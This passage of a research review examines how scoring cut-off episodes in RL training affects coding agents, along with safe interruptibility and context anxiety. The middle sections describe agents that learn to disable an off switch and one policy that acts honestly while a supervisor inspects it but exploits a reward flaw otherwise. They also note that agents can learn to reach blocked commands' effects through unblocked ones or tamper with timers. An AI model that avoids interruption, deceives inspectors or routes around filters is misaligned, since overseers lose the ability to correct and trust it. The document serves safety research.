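The ∇q term makes finished work more accurate, and the ∇P(U) term makes the agent finish more often. Giving cut-off episodes zero reward keeps the ∇P(U) term at full strength. Masking cut-off episodes but keeping their zeros in the baseline multiplies that term by the share of episodes that are cut off. In the group of eight, that share is a quarter, so the term falls to a quarter of its full strength.

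If cut-off episodes are left out of the baseline, training puts no pressure on the agent to finish. It improves only the success rate among finished episodes, which an agent can raise by never submitting a doubtful patch. As the agent does this, q and the baseline both rise, which strengthens the incentive to run into the limit. If the zeros from cut-off episodes stay in the baseline, extra cut-offs lower it and weaken that incentive. A trainer who masks cut-off episodes therefore has a good reason to keep their zeros in the baseline.

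Masking is neutral when nothing the agent does can affect whether the trainer excludes the episode, because ∇P(U) is then zero. A container that fails to start meets this condition, so excluding that episode is safe. A crash halfway through an episode may not meet it, because the agent's own commands might have exhausted the machine's memory. If the trainer excludes every crash, then crashing the sandbox is also equivalent to receiving the baseline reward. Discarding episodes at a weight update raises a milder version of the same problem, because an agent can make a discard more likely by taking longer.

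### Why the experiments disagree

Three teams have compared masking with another rule and seen training collapse, but they don't agree on which rule caused it.

| Experiment | What masking was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Apparently full credit for a correct patch, submitted or not | Masking prevented or delayed the collapse |
| Song and colleagues | Forced submission at 0.5 | Masking led to collapse |
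| Geng and colleagues | Zero reward | Zero reward led to collapse |

Together AI trained a 14-billion-parameter model with and without masking. It explains the result by suggesting that an agent may write a correct fix in its first ten steps without realising it, then edit unrelated files until the episode runs out. Rewarding such an episode reinforces the pointless edits along with the fix. This makes sense only if the run without masking gave credit for patches the agent never submitted. Full credit would give the unsubmitted correct patch in the group of eight an advantage of +0.5, the same as a deliberate success. The experiment is therefore evidence against full credit, but it doesn't show how masking compares with zero reward or a discount.

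Song and colleagues tried the same masking and found that the average reward fell steadily until training collapsed. With forced submission at 0.5, the reward rose steadily and the episodes grew longer. In 24.3% of its cut-off episodes, their agent had a correct fix but hadn't submitted it, which they attribute mostly to a lack of confidence. The agent also wrote some tests so strict that its own correct code failed them.

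Masking is badly suited to an agent that already submits too rarely. At the start of training, the average reward was about 0.35. If that was also the typical baseline, masking a cut-off episode had the same effect as giving it a reward of 0.35, while submitting the same code would have earned an average of 0.243. The comparison is rough, because cut-offs are probably more common on harder tasks, where the baseline is lower. But it suggests that masking may have given the agent another reason not to submit.

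Giving cut-off episodes zero reward may not have worked for this agent either. Elsewhere in the paper, Song and colleagues attribute a collapse to zero rewards for cut-off episodes, which failed to reinforce partial progress. It isn't clear whether they mean the same run. Both descriptions could fit a single run if the masked episodes still counted as zeros in the baseline.

The collapse that Geng and colleagues describe happened when cut-off episodes simply received zero reward. Average reward rose at first and then fell below its starting level, while the amount of text per turn fell to less than a third of what it had been. Their explanation is that a cut-off episode with zero reward has a negative advantage on every token, and the longest episodes contain the most tokens. The model can reduce this penalty by solving the task or by writing less. But with shorter turns, more episodes reached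 the turn limit, which produced more zero rewards and more pressure to write less.

Geng and colleagues then masked the cut-off episodes but still counted their zero scores in the baseline. On the plasma physics tasks, the average reward among completed episodes alone rose from 0.683 to 0.883, so the improvement didn't come only from fewer cut-offs. On 14 tasks held out from training, the average reward rose from 0.357 to 0.857.

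The share of cut-offs fell sharply under a rule that can make hitting a limit attractive. This seems to conflict with the derivation, but the derivation describes only one of several pressures. An agent that learns to repair the code sooner will finish more often however cut-offs are scored. Keeping the zeros in the baseline also preserved some of the pressure to finish, about 40% of it at the start, when limits were ending roughly 40% of episodes. And the instructions told the agent where each bug was, so it may seldom have had good reason to doubt its patch.

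Golubev and colleagues warn that masking episodes in which an agent was stuck in a loop can make loops more common, because it removes the examples that would have taught the agent not to repeat itself. They did not run an experiment to measure this effect. They also object that filtering breaks the assumption that the training data reflect the model's actual behaviour. The term −b ∇P(U) in the derivation is the resulting bias. A looping agent rarely finishes, so masking has the same effect as scoring its loops at the baseline.

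A trainer could penalise the loops directly. Tang and colleagues deduct 0.1 from an unsuccessful episode that keeps repeating stock phrases, and another 0.1 from any episode that repeats a search. They also deduct 0.1 when an unsuccessful agent uses up its allowance for a single turn without calling a tool. However, they don't let the total fall below zero, so an episode that loops until it is cut off and earns nothing for its answer scores 0 with or without the deductions. The loop penalty therefore affects only answers that are partly right, and misses the episodes that worry Golubev and colleagues most.

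The experiments probably disagree mostly because they compared masking with different rules. Masking can look good next to full credit for cut-offs, which reinforces aimless work, or next to zero reward, which punishes long attempts at hard tasks. Forced submission at 0.5 avoids the worst of both, since it distinguishes good unfinished work from bad and still gives more reward when the agent submits on its own. All three results would fit a ranking with discounted forced submission first, masking second, and zero reward and full credit below them. Confirming this would require testing all four rules on the same agent and tasks.

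Song and colleagues offer another explanation for why their result differs from Together AI's. DeepSWE started reinforcement learning directly from a general model and trained on fairly easy tasks. Their own agent had first learned from tens of thousands of successful long episodes by stronger models, and it trained on a harder mixture. These differences could well matter because they affect what the cut-off episodes contain. Little is lost by dropping episodes that are mostly aimless, but if a quarter of them hold a correct fix, dropping them removes many useful examples from training. Before choosing a rule, a developer could run the hidden tests on a sample of cut-off episodes, as Song and colleagues did.

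Chance may also explain part of the difference. Training can collapse for many reasons, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much their results vary between runs. Together AI says only that masking "prevents or delays" collapse, so a longer run with masking might still have collapsed.

### When every attempt runs out

When all eight attempts reach the turn limit, zero reward gives eight scores of 0 and the length penalty gives eight scores of −1, so every advantage is zero under either rule. Masking leaves no episodes to train on. The arithmetic puzzle with a cap of 256 tokens failed this way. Forced submission can still teach the agent something if some attempts contain a correct patch and others don't. If two of the eight do, and each earns a reward of 0.5, the average reward is 0.125. The two correct attempts get an advantage of +0.375 and the other six get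 −0.125.

Groups like this still use as much compute as any other, so trainers try to avoid them. In a first round of eight attempts per task, Zhang and colleagues' screening model failed every attempt on about 83% of their feature-building tasks. Their system now reserves a fixed share of attempts for unsolved tasks and temporarily stops sampling a task after repeated failures.

Before the second stage of training, Golubev and colleagues removed every task that the agent had never solved, assuming that those tasks were probably impossible. But an agent limited to 40 turns can never solve a task that takes 60, so some of the removed tasks may have become solvable when the limit rose to 80.

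## When a learning agent gains by avoiding interruption

How an agent responds to getting zero reward when it is cut off depends on its learning algorithm and on what it can do about the limit. Most of the theory comes from small simulated worlds, where an agent can try every action thousands of times and researchers can compare what it learns with the best possible behaviour.

### Tasks that end and tasks that a limit cuts off

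*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two reasons for stopping an episode after a fixed number of steps. In a *time-limited* task, the deadline is part of the job, and nothing that happens after it matters. In a *time-unlimited* task, the agent should do well for as long as it runs, and developers use a limit in training only to restart it often and give it varied experience. A walking robot that engineers reset every 300 steps has a time-unlimited task if they want it to keep walking beyond step 300.

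If the deadline is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent can stay put for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, but every later step in the trap gives a reward of −1. The best strategy is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent that can't tell which step is the last can't learn this, so its best strategy is never to jump.

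The time limit looks random to an agent that cannot tell how many steps have passed, and the apparent risk of an episode ending in a given place depends on the agent's behavior. Suppose every episode lasts T steps. If the agent stays in its starting position throughout, episodes seem to end there with a probability of 1/T per step, but if it always leaves at once, they never end there. The agent may therefore associate a place with a risk that comes from the time limit.

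Pardo and colleagues gave their agents the remaining time as an extra input, but note that the elapsed time is enough if the limit never changes. A coding agent has its history in its context window, so the DeepChem agent could in principle have learned its turn limit from experience. It would then have had to unlearn that limit when the developers raised it.

Knowing the remaining time also changes which risks are worth taking. In another of their tests, the agent drives a car stuck in slow traffic, nine slots from its exit, and gets a reward only for reaching the exit in time. Staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. One slot from the exit with one step left, the agent should overtake. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake only if that fails. This gets the car to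 the exit 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away and trying again if the car hasn't moved. Agents that knew the remaining time learned to adapt this way, while agents that didn't settled on various fixed mixtures of caution and risk.

Hurrying near a deadline can be the right thing for an agent to learn, but it is a mistake if the deadline exists only in training. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward. When the agent had information about the 300-step limit on its episodes, it learned to throw itself forward at the end, gaining a little distance before it fell.

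For time-unlimited tasks, they recommend *bootstrapping at a cut-off*. Many learning algorithms maintain a value estimate v̂(s), which predicts the total reward the agent will collect from situation s onwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the previous situation towards a target y:

y = r, if the task itself ended

y = r + γ v̂(s′), otherwise, including when a time limit ended the episode

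Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the situation after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the estimate is accurate, the agent loses nothing on average from a cut-off, because it gets credit for the rewards it would have received later.

A small grid world shows the difference between the two treatments. The agent gains 50 points for reaching one corner and 20 for reaching the opposite corner, loses 1 point per move, and has three steps before a limit ends the episode. An agent given the remaining time learned to stay put when both corners were too far away. An agent trained with bootstrapping always headed for the 50-point corner, which is right if the limit won't apply later and wasteful if it will. An agent with neither always headed for the nearest corner, even when it couldn't get there in time, which is wrong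 in both cases.

Bootstrapping also worked for the hopping robot. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, it could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

Coding tasks have features of both kinds. Developers want fixes within a reasonable limit, but some set a tighter limit in training than in evaluation, so a long repair can fail in training because of a limit that won't apply later. If the agent reached the limit with a 60% chance of eventually passing the tests, bootstrapping would credit it with 0.6 instead of 0.

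Pardo and colleagues point out that the method works for any cause of early termination, but only if the value estimates are reliable. Most language-model training has no such estimates. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that most methods score the whole episode without learning a value function, and that few researchers have explored bootstrapping. To bootstrap at cut-offs, a developer would first have to train a model to predict success from a half-finished repair.

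### Safe interruptibility

The warehouse robot in Orseau and Armstrong's example learned to stay indoors because its algorithm treated the shutdowns as part of the task. Their solution begins by modelling an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in the world. For a while, the agent follows an *interruption policy*, such as standing still, and then it goes back to its own. The probability that it takes action a in situation s is

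θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s)

where π is the agent's own policy, π_INT is the interruption policy, and I(s) is the chance that the situation calls for an interruption. The factor θ starts below 1, so that some interruptions don't take effect and the agent can still explore, and rises towards 1 over time.

An agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy converges on what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. That policy may not collect the most reward under interruptions, as one of their examples shows. The agent can stay where nobody interrupts it and earn a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to a place where it can earn 1 per step but an interruption may force it to take an action that earns no reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions take effect at least half of the time, moving is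 worth less than 1.75. An agent that maximises reward then stays, while a safely interruptible agent still moves.

Orseau and Armstrong compare two classic algorithms that learn a table of values Q(s, a), each of which estimates the future reward from taking action a in situation s. The algorithms differ in what they assume about the next action, a′:

| Algorithm | Target for updating Q(s, a) | What happens if someone forces the next action |
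|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ × the value of the *best* next action | The target doesn't change |
| Sarsa | r + γ × the value of the next action *actually taken* | The target falls if the forced action is a poor one |

If a person makes the robot stand still, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the actions that led there, so the robot learns to avoid being stopped. Q-learning computes its estimates as if the robot will be free to take the best action at the next step. Orseau and Armstrong prove that, in a finite world where the agent keeps trying every action in every state, Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

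Orseau and Armstrong leave open two cases that matter for coding agents. One is policy search, which adjusts the agent's behaviour directly and includes the methods that developers use to train language models. The other is a scheduled interruption that the agent knows about in advance, which they think "may require a completely different solution". A turn limit with a visible countdown is close to a scheduled interruption. They would want the agent to accept the interruption and prepare for it, so that the interruption does as little harm as possible. By that standard, an agent that gets its best patch ready before the last turn is doing the right thing.

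Their proofs also assume that the agent carries on after the interruption. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that an agent gets less total reward if someone ends its trial early. Switching off learning when someone presses the stop button doesn't prevent this loss if the trial ends there too. According to Leike and colleagues, the paper proposes continuing the interrupted episode in a simulation.

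### The off-switch experiment

In the interruption test designed by Leike and colleagues, a robot walks through a narrow corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the robot, which then stays there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, but reaching it makes the route longer.

Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and the route past the button takes fourteen. The direct route earns 40 points half of the time and loses 100 the other half, when the agent is interrupted, for an average of −30. Pressing the button first earns 36 every time. The designers wanted an agent that ignores the button, so their hidden safety score counts only the episodes without an interruption, which gives the direct route 40 and pressing the button 36.

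Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly using the actions it has just taken, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not, but only because of a small change to the code. When an interruption replaced the agent's intended move left with a move up, the update recorded the move up. If it had recorded the intended move, Rainbow would have learned that moving left in that cell leads nowhere, which is a reason to disable the interruption.

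### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise these results. In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, the agent executes the action its policy selects. They add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in situation s when the agent's policy is π. The function can represent an overseer who blocks certain actions, a robot with a damaged motor, or even an overseer who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act.

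They then analyse four objectives that learning algorithms pursue. Without modifications, all four lead to the same behaviour.

- **Reward maximisation** looks for the policy with the highest total reward, whatever happens in between. Evolution strategies, which try out many slightly different policies and keep the better ones, work this way.
- **Bellman optimality** computes each action's value by assuming that the best action will follow, as Q-learning does.
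- **Virtual policy value** assumes that the agent's own choice will follow. This is the repaired version of Sarsa.
- **Empirical policy value** uses the action that was really executed next, as ordinary Sarsa does.

An agent can avoid modifications in two ways. It can steer towards situations where they are rarer, for instance by disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy to avoid triggering them, for instance by looking harmless to an inspector.

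| Objective | Reason to seek situations with fewer modifications? | Reason to change its policy to avoid triggering them? | Disabled the off switch in their test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | No | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | No | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Yes | No | Yes |

Leike and colleagues attributed their results to the difference between *on-policy* algorithms, which learn the value of what the agent currently does, and *off-policy* ones, which can learn about a different policy. But the repaired Sarsa is on-policy and still leaves the off switch alone. Whether an algorithm does so depends on how it estimates future reward when it values an action.

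In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. The reward for doing it honestly is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either setting. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3. The environment overrides the agent's choice of setting 10% of the time.

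Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw in both settings. The supervisor caught them every time, so their reward averaged about −2.6. Ordinary Sarsa predicted trouble in reality, so it chose to exploit the simulation and earned about 0.6. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, about 2.7, which was to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. An honest agent would have earned 1.8. Langlois and Everitt prefer the agents that kept getting caught, because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

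Algorithms that ignore interruptions also ignore damage that the agent does to itself. In a third test, a robot can get a small reward by drinking whisky, after which most of its moves are random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, while those that disabled the switch avoided it.

A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests by choosing what counts as a modification. If the algorithm records the action the agent intended and treats the consequences as part of the world, Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. By the same reasoning, if an interruption simply ends the episode, an agent trained with Q-learning has an incentive to avoid the interruption too.

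Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show how strong this effect can be. They trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft while an overseer triggered an emergency stop whenever the craft behaved badly. Training started from a policy that could already land to some extent and encouraged the agent to stay close to it. In one test, the stops carried no penalty, so the policy should have stayed the same. But the algorithm recorded each stop as the end of the task, and the agent learned to avoid stops while its landing success rate collapsed. They explain that an agent loses all the reward it could still have earned when its episode ends, and that this loss outweighed every other part of the objective.

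Their algorithm was off-policy, like Q-learning, so an off-policy method offers no protection when a stop counts as a real ending. Bootstrapping at the stop did help. With that change and a penalty of 1 per stop, their agents landed successfully about 99% of the time. Even when false alarms were frequent enough to interrupt 90% of good landings in training, the success rate was 91%. A comparison method that only tried to minimise stops sometimes learned to stay away from the ground, which prevented both stops and landings.

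### Training on whole-episode reward

Training a language-model agent on outcome reward is closest to reward maximisation. The algorithm scores each action by what actually happened afterwards, not by what the agent would have preferred to do next, so giving a cut-off episode a reward of zero lowers the score of every action that led up to the cut-off.

A turn limit ends the episode without changing the agent's commands, so it is part of the agent's environment during training. When no actions are modified, all four of Langlois and Everitt's objectives are equivalent, and all of them take the limit into account. Switching to a method like Q-learning would therefore not make a coding agent indifferent to cut-offs that count as endings.

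The same conclusion applies to blocked commands. When NVIDIA's filter refuses to run `killall`, training still adjusts the probability of the text the model wrote, much as Rainbow would have done without the change to its code. The agent can therefore learn which commands the filter blocks and which unblocked commands achieve the same result.

The analogy with reward maximisation is loose in several respects, though. An algorithm can learn from total reward and still fail to maximise it. Langlois and Everitt showed this with REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind most language-model training, in a choice between actions worth 1, 0 and −1. Their test inverted the agent's preferences, so the actions it favoured were the least likely to happen. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and averaged 0.55, while REINFORCE averaged −0.54, slightly worse than Q-learning. Langlois and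 Everitt leave the explanation to future work, but a likely reason is that REINFORCE assumes the agent's own policy produced the executed action. That assumption holds for the text a language model writes, so this particular failure probably doesn't carry over to language models.

A more important difference is how much of its possible behavior the agent gets to try. Langlois and Everitt trained agents for at least ten million steps in grid worlds with only a handful of situations. In the experiment with the supervisor, evolution strategies needed far more data than the other algorithms to find the deceptive policy. A coding agent may attempt each task only a few dozen times, and it can produce an astronomical number of command sequences. According to Yang, Jiang and colleagues, exploration in language-model training comes mainly from randomness in choosing each word. The agent therefore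 tries small variations on what it already does, and training reinforces the better ones, so it can easily miss a strategy that would get more reward.

Language models also generalise, unlike the tables used in the small worlds. What Sarsa learns about the off switch in one grid doesn't carry over to another. A language model that learns to shorten its work on one set of tasks may do so everywhere, including where there is no limit. It has also learned a lot about computers before its training as an agent starts, so it may plan to disable a timer without first coming across one by accident.

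### A 1% risk at every step

A calculation shows when an agent gains by hurrying and when it gains by avoiding interruption. Suppose that at every step there is a 1% chance that a crash or an overloaded server ends the episode with zero reward. The agent can choose among three plans. Without interruption, a short plan of 20 steps solves the task 60% of the time, and a long plan of 60 steps, which includes more testing, solves it 80% of the time. In the third plan, the agent uses five extra steps at the start to remove the risk and then follows the long plan.

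| Plan | Steps at risk | Chance of no cut-off | Success without a cut-off | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| Long | 60 | 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Long, after removing the risk | 5 | 0.99⁵ = 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.76 |

With no risk of a crash, the long plan is clearly better. With a 1% risk per step, the short plan is better, even though the agent can do nothing to prevent a crash. The two plans are equally good at a risk of about 0.72% per step. Hurrying is therefore not evidence that an agent is trying to defeat the limit, since it can be the better plan even when the agent has no control over the limit.

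Random cut-offs with zero reward work like a discount factor. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that a constant, known risk of termination is equivalent to discounting, where γ is the chance that the episode continues after each step. A 1% risk per step corresponds to γ = 0.99. Yang, Jiang and colleagues report that nearly all language-model training uses γ = 1, so a successful answer earns the same reward whatever its length. If crashes and busy servers regularly turn long episodes into zeros, they bring back a preference for short episodes that the developers had left out.

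Which plan is better also depends on how the trainer scores cut-offs. With loss masking, which has the same expected effect as giving a cut-off a reward equal to the baseline, the long plan becomes better again once the baseline is above about 0.2.

A fixed turn limit works differently, because the risk of interruption is zero until the last turn and then certain. If the limit is 80 turns, both plans fit and the long one is better. If it is 50, the long plan earns nothing. But an agent rarely knows in advance how long a repair will take. Suppose the long plan takes 40 turns half of the time and 80 turns the other half. A limit of 60 then halves its value to 0.4, which makes the short plan better again. An agent that can't predict how long its work will take may therefore have reason to hurry well before the limit is close.

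In this example, the agent gains much more reward by removing the risk than by hurrying. Removing the risk would still yield slightly more than the short plan even if it took 48 extra steps instead of five. Hurrying requires only that the risk of a cut-off grows with time and that the lost reward outweighs what the extra work would gain. Avoiding the cut-off also requires an action that lowers the risk, which the agent has to try during training.

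The need to try it can make a large difference. Suppose the agent follows the short and long plans about equally often and removes the risk in only one of every 1,000 attempts. With eight attempts per task, fewer than 1% of the groups contain an example. In the simplest model of policy-gradient training, the algorithm keeps one preference score for each plan and changes it in proportion to

p × (V − V̄)

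where p is how often the agent follows the plan, V is the plan's expected reward and V̄ is the average over all plans. At the start, this makes the push towards the short plan about 44 times as strong as the push towards removing the risk, although removing the risk pays far more. If training went on long enough, avoidance would win, but a real training run might end first. If the agent never tried to remove the risk, no amount of training would reinforce it directly.

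Hurrying is easier for an agent to discover, because attempts at the same task naturally vary in length. When the shorter attempts in a group score better, training shifts the agent towards them.

How an agent can lower the risk of interruption depends on the limit. The program that counts turns usually runs outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot disable it, but the agent can combine several commands into one turn. The agent may be able to tamper with a timer inside the sandbox. If stopping the timer saves as much reward as running a slow job in the background, which is good engineering, training on outcome reward reinforces whichever one the agent tries.

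## Do agents hurry as a limit approaches?

The best-known case of an agent hurrying is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. It tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled, sometimes with plenty of room left. Developers call this *context anxiety*. Cut-offs in training could have caused it, but so could several other things. In some training runs, however, agents take more turns as they learn.

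### Context anxiety in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, noticed that Sonnet 4.5 hurried near its context limit while rebuilding Devin around the model. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reported gains of 18% in planning and 12% in end-to-end tests, but also differences in how the model managed its own work that made Cognition rethink Devin's design. According to *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025), a Fortune article, the model started summarising its work unprompted near the limit and made quicker decisions in order to finish. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that space was running out, even if there was plenty left. It also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

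Cognition stopped the shortcuts by switching on a test mode of Sonnet 4.5 that had a context window of a million tokens, but letting the model use only 200,000 of them. The model's ordinary window was also 200,000 tokens, so the agent had no more usable space than before. It therefore seems to have taken shortcuts because the limit appeared close, not because it was really short of space.

Anthropic had the same problem with its own coding agents. In a 2026 engineering post about agents that build whole applications, it compares two ways to continue when the context window fills up. *Compaction* replaces the earlier part of the episode with a summary, and the same agent carries on. A *context reset* clears the window and starts a new agent, which reads a handover document describing the state of the work and the next steps. Even with compaction, Sonnet 4.5 still wrapped up work too early,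 so Anthropic had to use resets. The resets made the system slower and more complicated, used extra tokens, and worked only if the handover document contained everything the next agent needed.

Anthropic's next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't need the resets. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when Anthropic ran the same system with Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". Because the surrounding system was the same, the improvement must have come from the model. The earlier post says, slightly more cautiously, that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour. Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction.

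Neither company has given numbers for how often Sonnet 4.5 stopped early or how much this hurt its work. The observations are still fairly convincing, because the two companies made them independently and both changed their products in response. Cognition's later experience is consistent with the Opus result. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* says Cognition trusts Claude Fable 5 to work overnight, though this is promotional material and doesn't discuss context anxiety.

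Researchers have since used the term for a milder behaviour. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) studied agents that can decide when to compact. In one condition, the prompt told them to consider compacting only once they had used 85% of their context budget. The table shows how full the context was, at the median, when an agent first compacted.

| Model | Context budget | With the 85% instruction | Without it |
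|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 128K tokens | about 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek | 256K tokens | 83% | 40% |
| Opus | 128K tokens | almost never compacted | 16% |

Without the instruction, Opus typically compacted after about 20,000 tokens, with more than 100,000 still free. This is only weak evidence of hurry, because an agent that compacts early can keep working on the task, whereas Sonnet 4.5 tried to end it. Early compaction can also save money. With a 32K budget, Kimi K3 processed 41% fewer input tokens in total when it managed its own context, although its maximum context size was the same under both strategies. But the summary may leave out something the agent needs later, so it is questionable whether the saving is worthwhile.

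### What might have caused it

No developer appears to have published an explanation of what caused context anxiety in Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes the behaviour and the remedy in two accounts, but does not say in either what in the model's training produced the behaviour or what changed for Opus 4.5.

Training cut-offs are an obvious possible cause. If long episodes often ended without reward, training would have favoured attempts that finished sooner. But Anthropic hasn't published how it scored cut-off episodes for this model. Developers of many other agents also train with context limits, and Opus 4.5 presumably had limits in training too. If cut-offs were responsible, Anthropic must have scored or displayed them differently for the two models.

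The visible token count is another possible cause. In its announcement of new context-management tools, Anthropic says that Sonnet 4.5 has built-in "context awareness", which tracks the available tokens throughout a conversation. Cognition described it as the first model to be aware of its own context window. This would explain why the behaviour showed up in this model and not earlier ones, since an agent can't hurry towards a limit it doesn't know about. It would also explain why a larger apparent window helped. It doesn't explain why the agent responded to a low count by cutting corners instead of, say, making its commands shorter. Training with both a visible count and unrewarded cut-offs could explain all of this, because the agent would have known when a cut-off was near and had a reason to hurry.

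Wrong token estimates probably made the problem worse. An agent that wants to finish within its limit should start economising when it expects to need more tokens than it has left. Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how many it had left. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Context* that reasoning models sometimes doubt themselves too early, partly because they can't accurately estimate how many tokens a task will take, and so fail problems they are able to solve. They also found that models can learn other strategies for long problems that avoid this.

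Other models make the opposite mistake. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let five models complete tasks without a limit, then replayed each attempt and asked the model at every turn how much more it would need. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, web research, bug fixing and running a simulated warehouse. In all twenty combinations of model and task, underestimates outnumbered overestimates. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 were the most accurate, but they also guessed too low. An agent that underestimates what it still needs will start economising too late.

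The models were also slow to recognise failure. In attempts that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth. Stopping an attempt as soon as the model judged it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts and cut the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If anything, these models should have given up sooner. However, they made their estimates during replays, so the experiment doesn't show how they would act on those estimates. It also doesn't test the models' sense of real time, since the only time budget was measured in simulated weeks in the warehouse.

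Prompts affect how agents use their context. In the experiment with the 85% instruction, the models compacted early by default, and the instruction made them compact later. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* notes that developers train many models to keep their context short, which may explain this default.

The habit could also come from ordinary text. Stories, emails and work logs often describe people cutting corners as a deadline approaches, and a model might learn the association before it has any training as an agent. Ordinary text is probably not enough by itself, though, since experiments have mostly found that models don't hurry when told that their budget is running out.

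### What agents do when told their budget

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested web research agents that could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages per question. After each tool call, a "Budget Tracker" showed the agent how many calls it had used and how many remained. The researchers tried this with three models on three sets of questions, without any extra training. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

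Agents without the tracker often stopped early for reasons unrelated to the limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro made only about 14 searches per question on average when it was allowed 100. It stopped because it judged that it had a good enough answer or was stuck, and the context window wasn't full either. The following results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web searching:

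| Limit per tool | Tracker | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |

With a limit of 10, the agent that could see its budget made slightly more searches than the agent that couldn't, opened nearly twice as many pages, and got better results. The tracker also included general advice on how to behave at different budget levels and an instruction to make the best use of its resources, so the count alone may not account for the improvement. Even so, the result shows that a visible countdown doesn't necessarily make an agent hurry.

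Song and colleagues cite this work as their reason for showing their bug-fixing agent the number of remaining steps throughout training. Their main results don't include a run without this information, so its effect is unknown. After reinforcement learning, the agent's episodes most often lasted between 120 and 140 turns out of a maximum of 150, so it didn't learn to finish far ahead of the limit. The version before reinforcement learning tended to submit earlier.

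An agent may exceed its budget even when it can see how much is left. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to carry out everyday digital tasks by writing code, and to navigate a text-based grid world. Every turn, the agent saw its total and remaining budget, measured in steps, tool calls or tokens. Before this training, the larger model solved 37% of the coding tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one solved 19%. With token budgets, the larger model exceeded its budget in more than half of its episodes.

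Training on task success alone didn't fix this. Those agents still saw the budget, but overspending didn't affect their reward, and they spent about the same amount whatever the budget was. Agents learned to adapt only when overspending had a consequence. Lamb and colleagues compared ten budget-dependent rewards, including these four. The last column shows the average gap between each one's success rate and that of the best method at the same budget.

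| What happened at the limit in training | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| The episode ended immediately | 7.56 points |
| The agent could continue, but the episode scored 0 | 3.33 points |
| The agent could continue, but the episode scored −1 | 6.00 points |
| The agent could continue, with penalties for how often and how far it overspent | 2.92 points |

The first two rules give the agent almost the same incentive, since both reward only success within the budget, but the immediate cut-off produced worse agents. Lamb and colleagues point out that when an episode continues past the limit and scores zero, training can also discourage the actions the agent took after the limit. With a cut-off, there are no such actions to learn from. They used one random seed per setting, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but their explanation of why cutting episodes off may teach pacing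 poorly is plausible.

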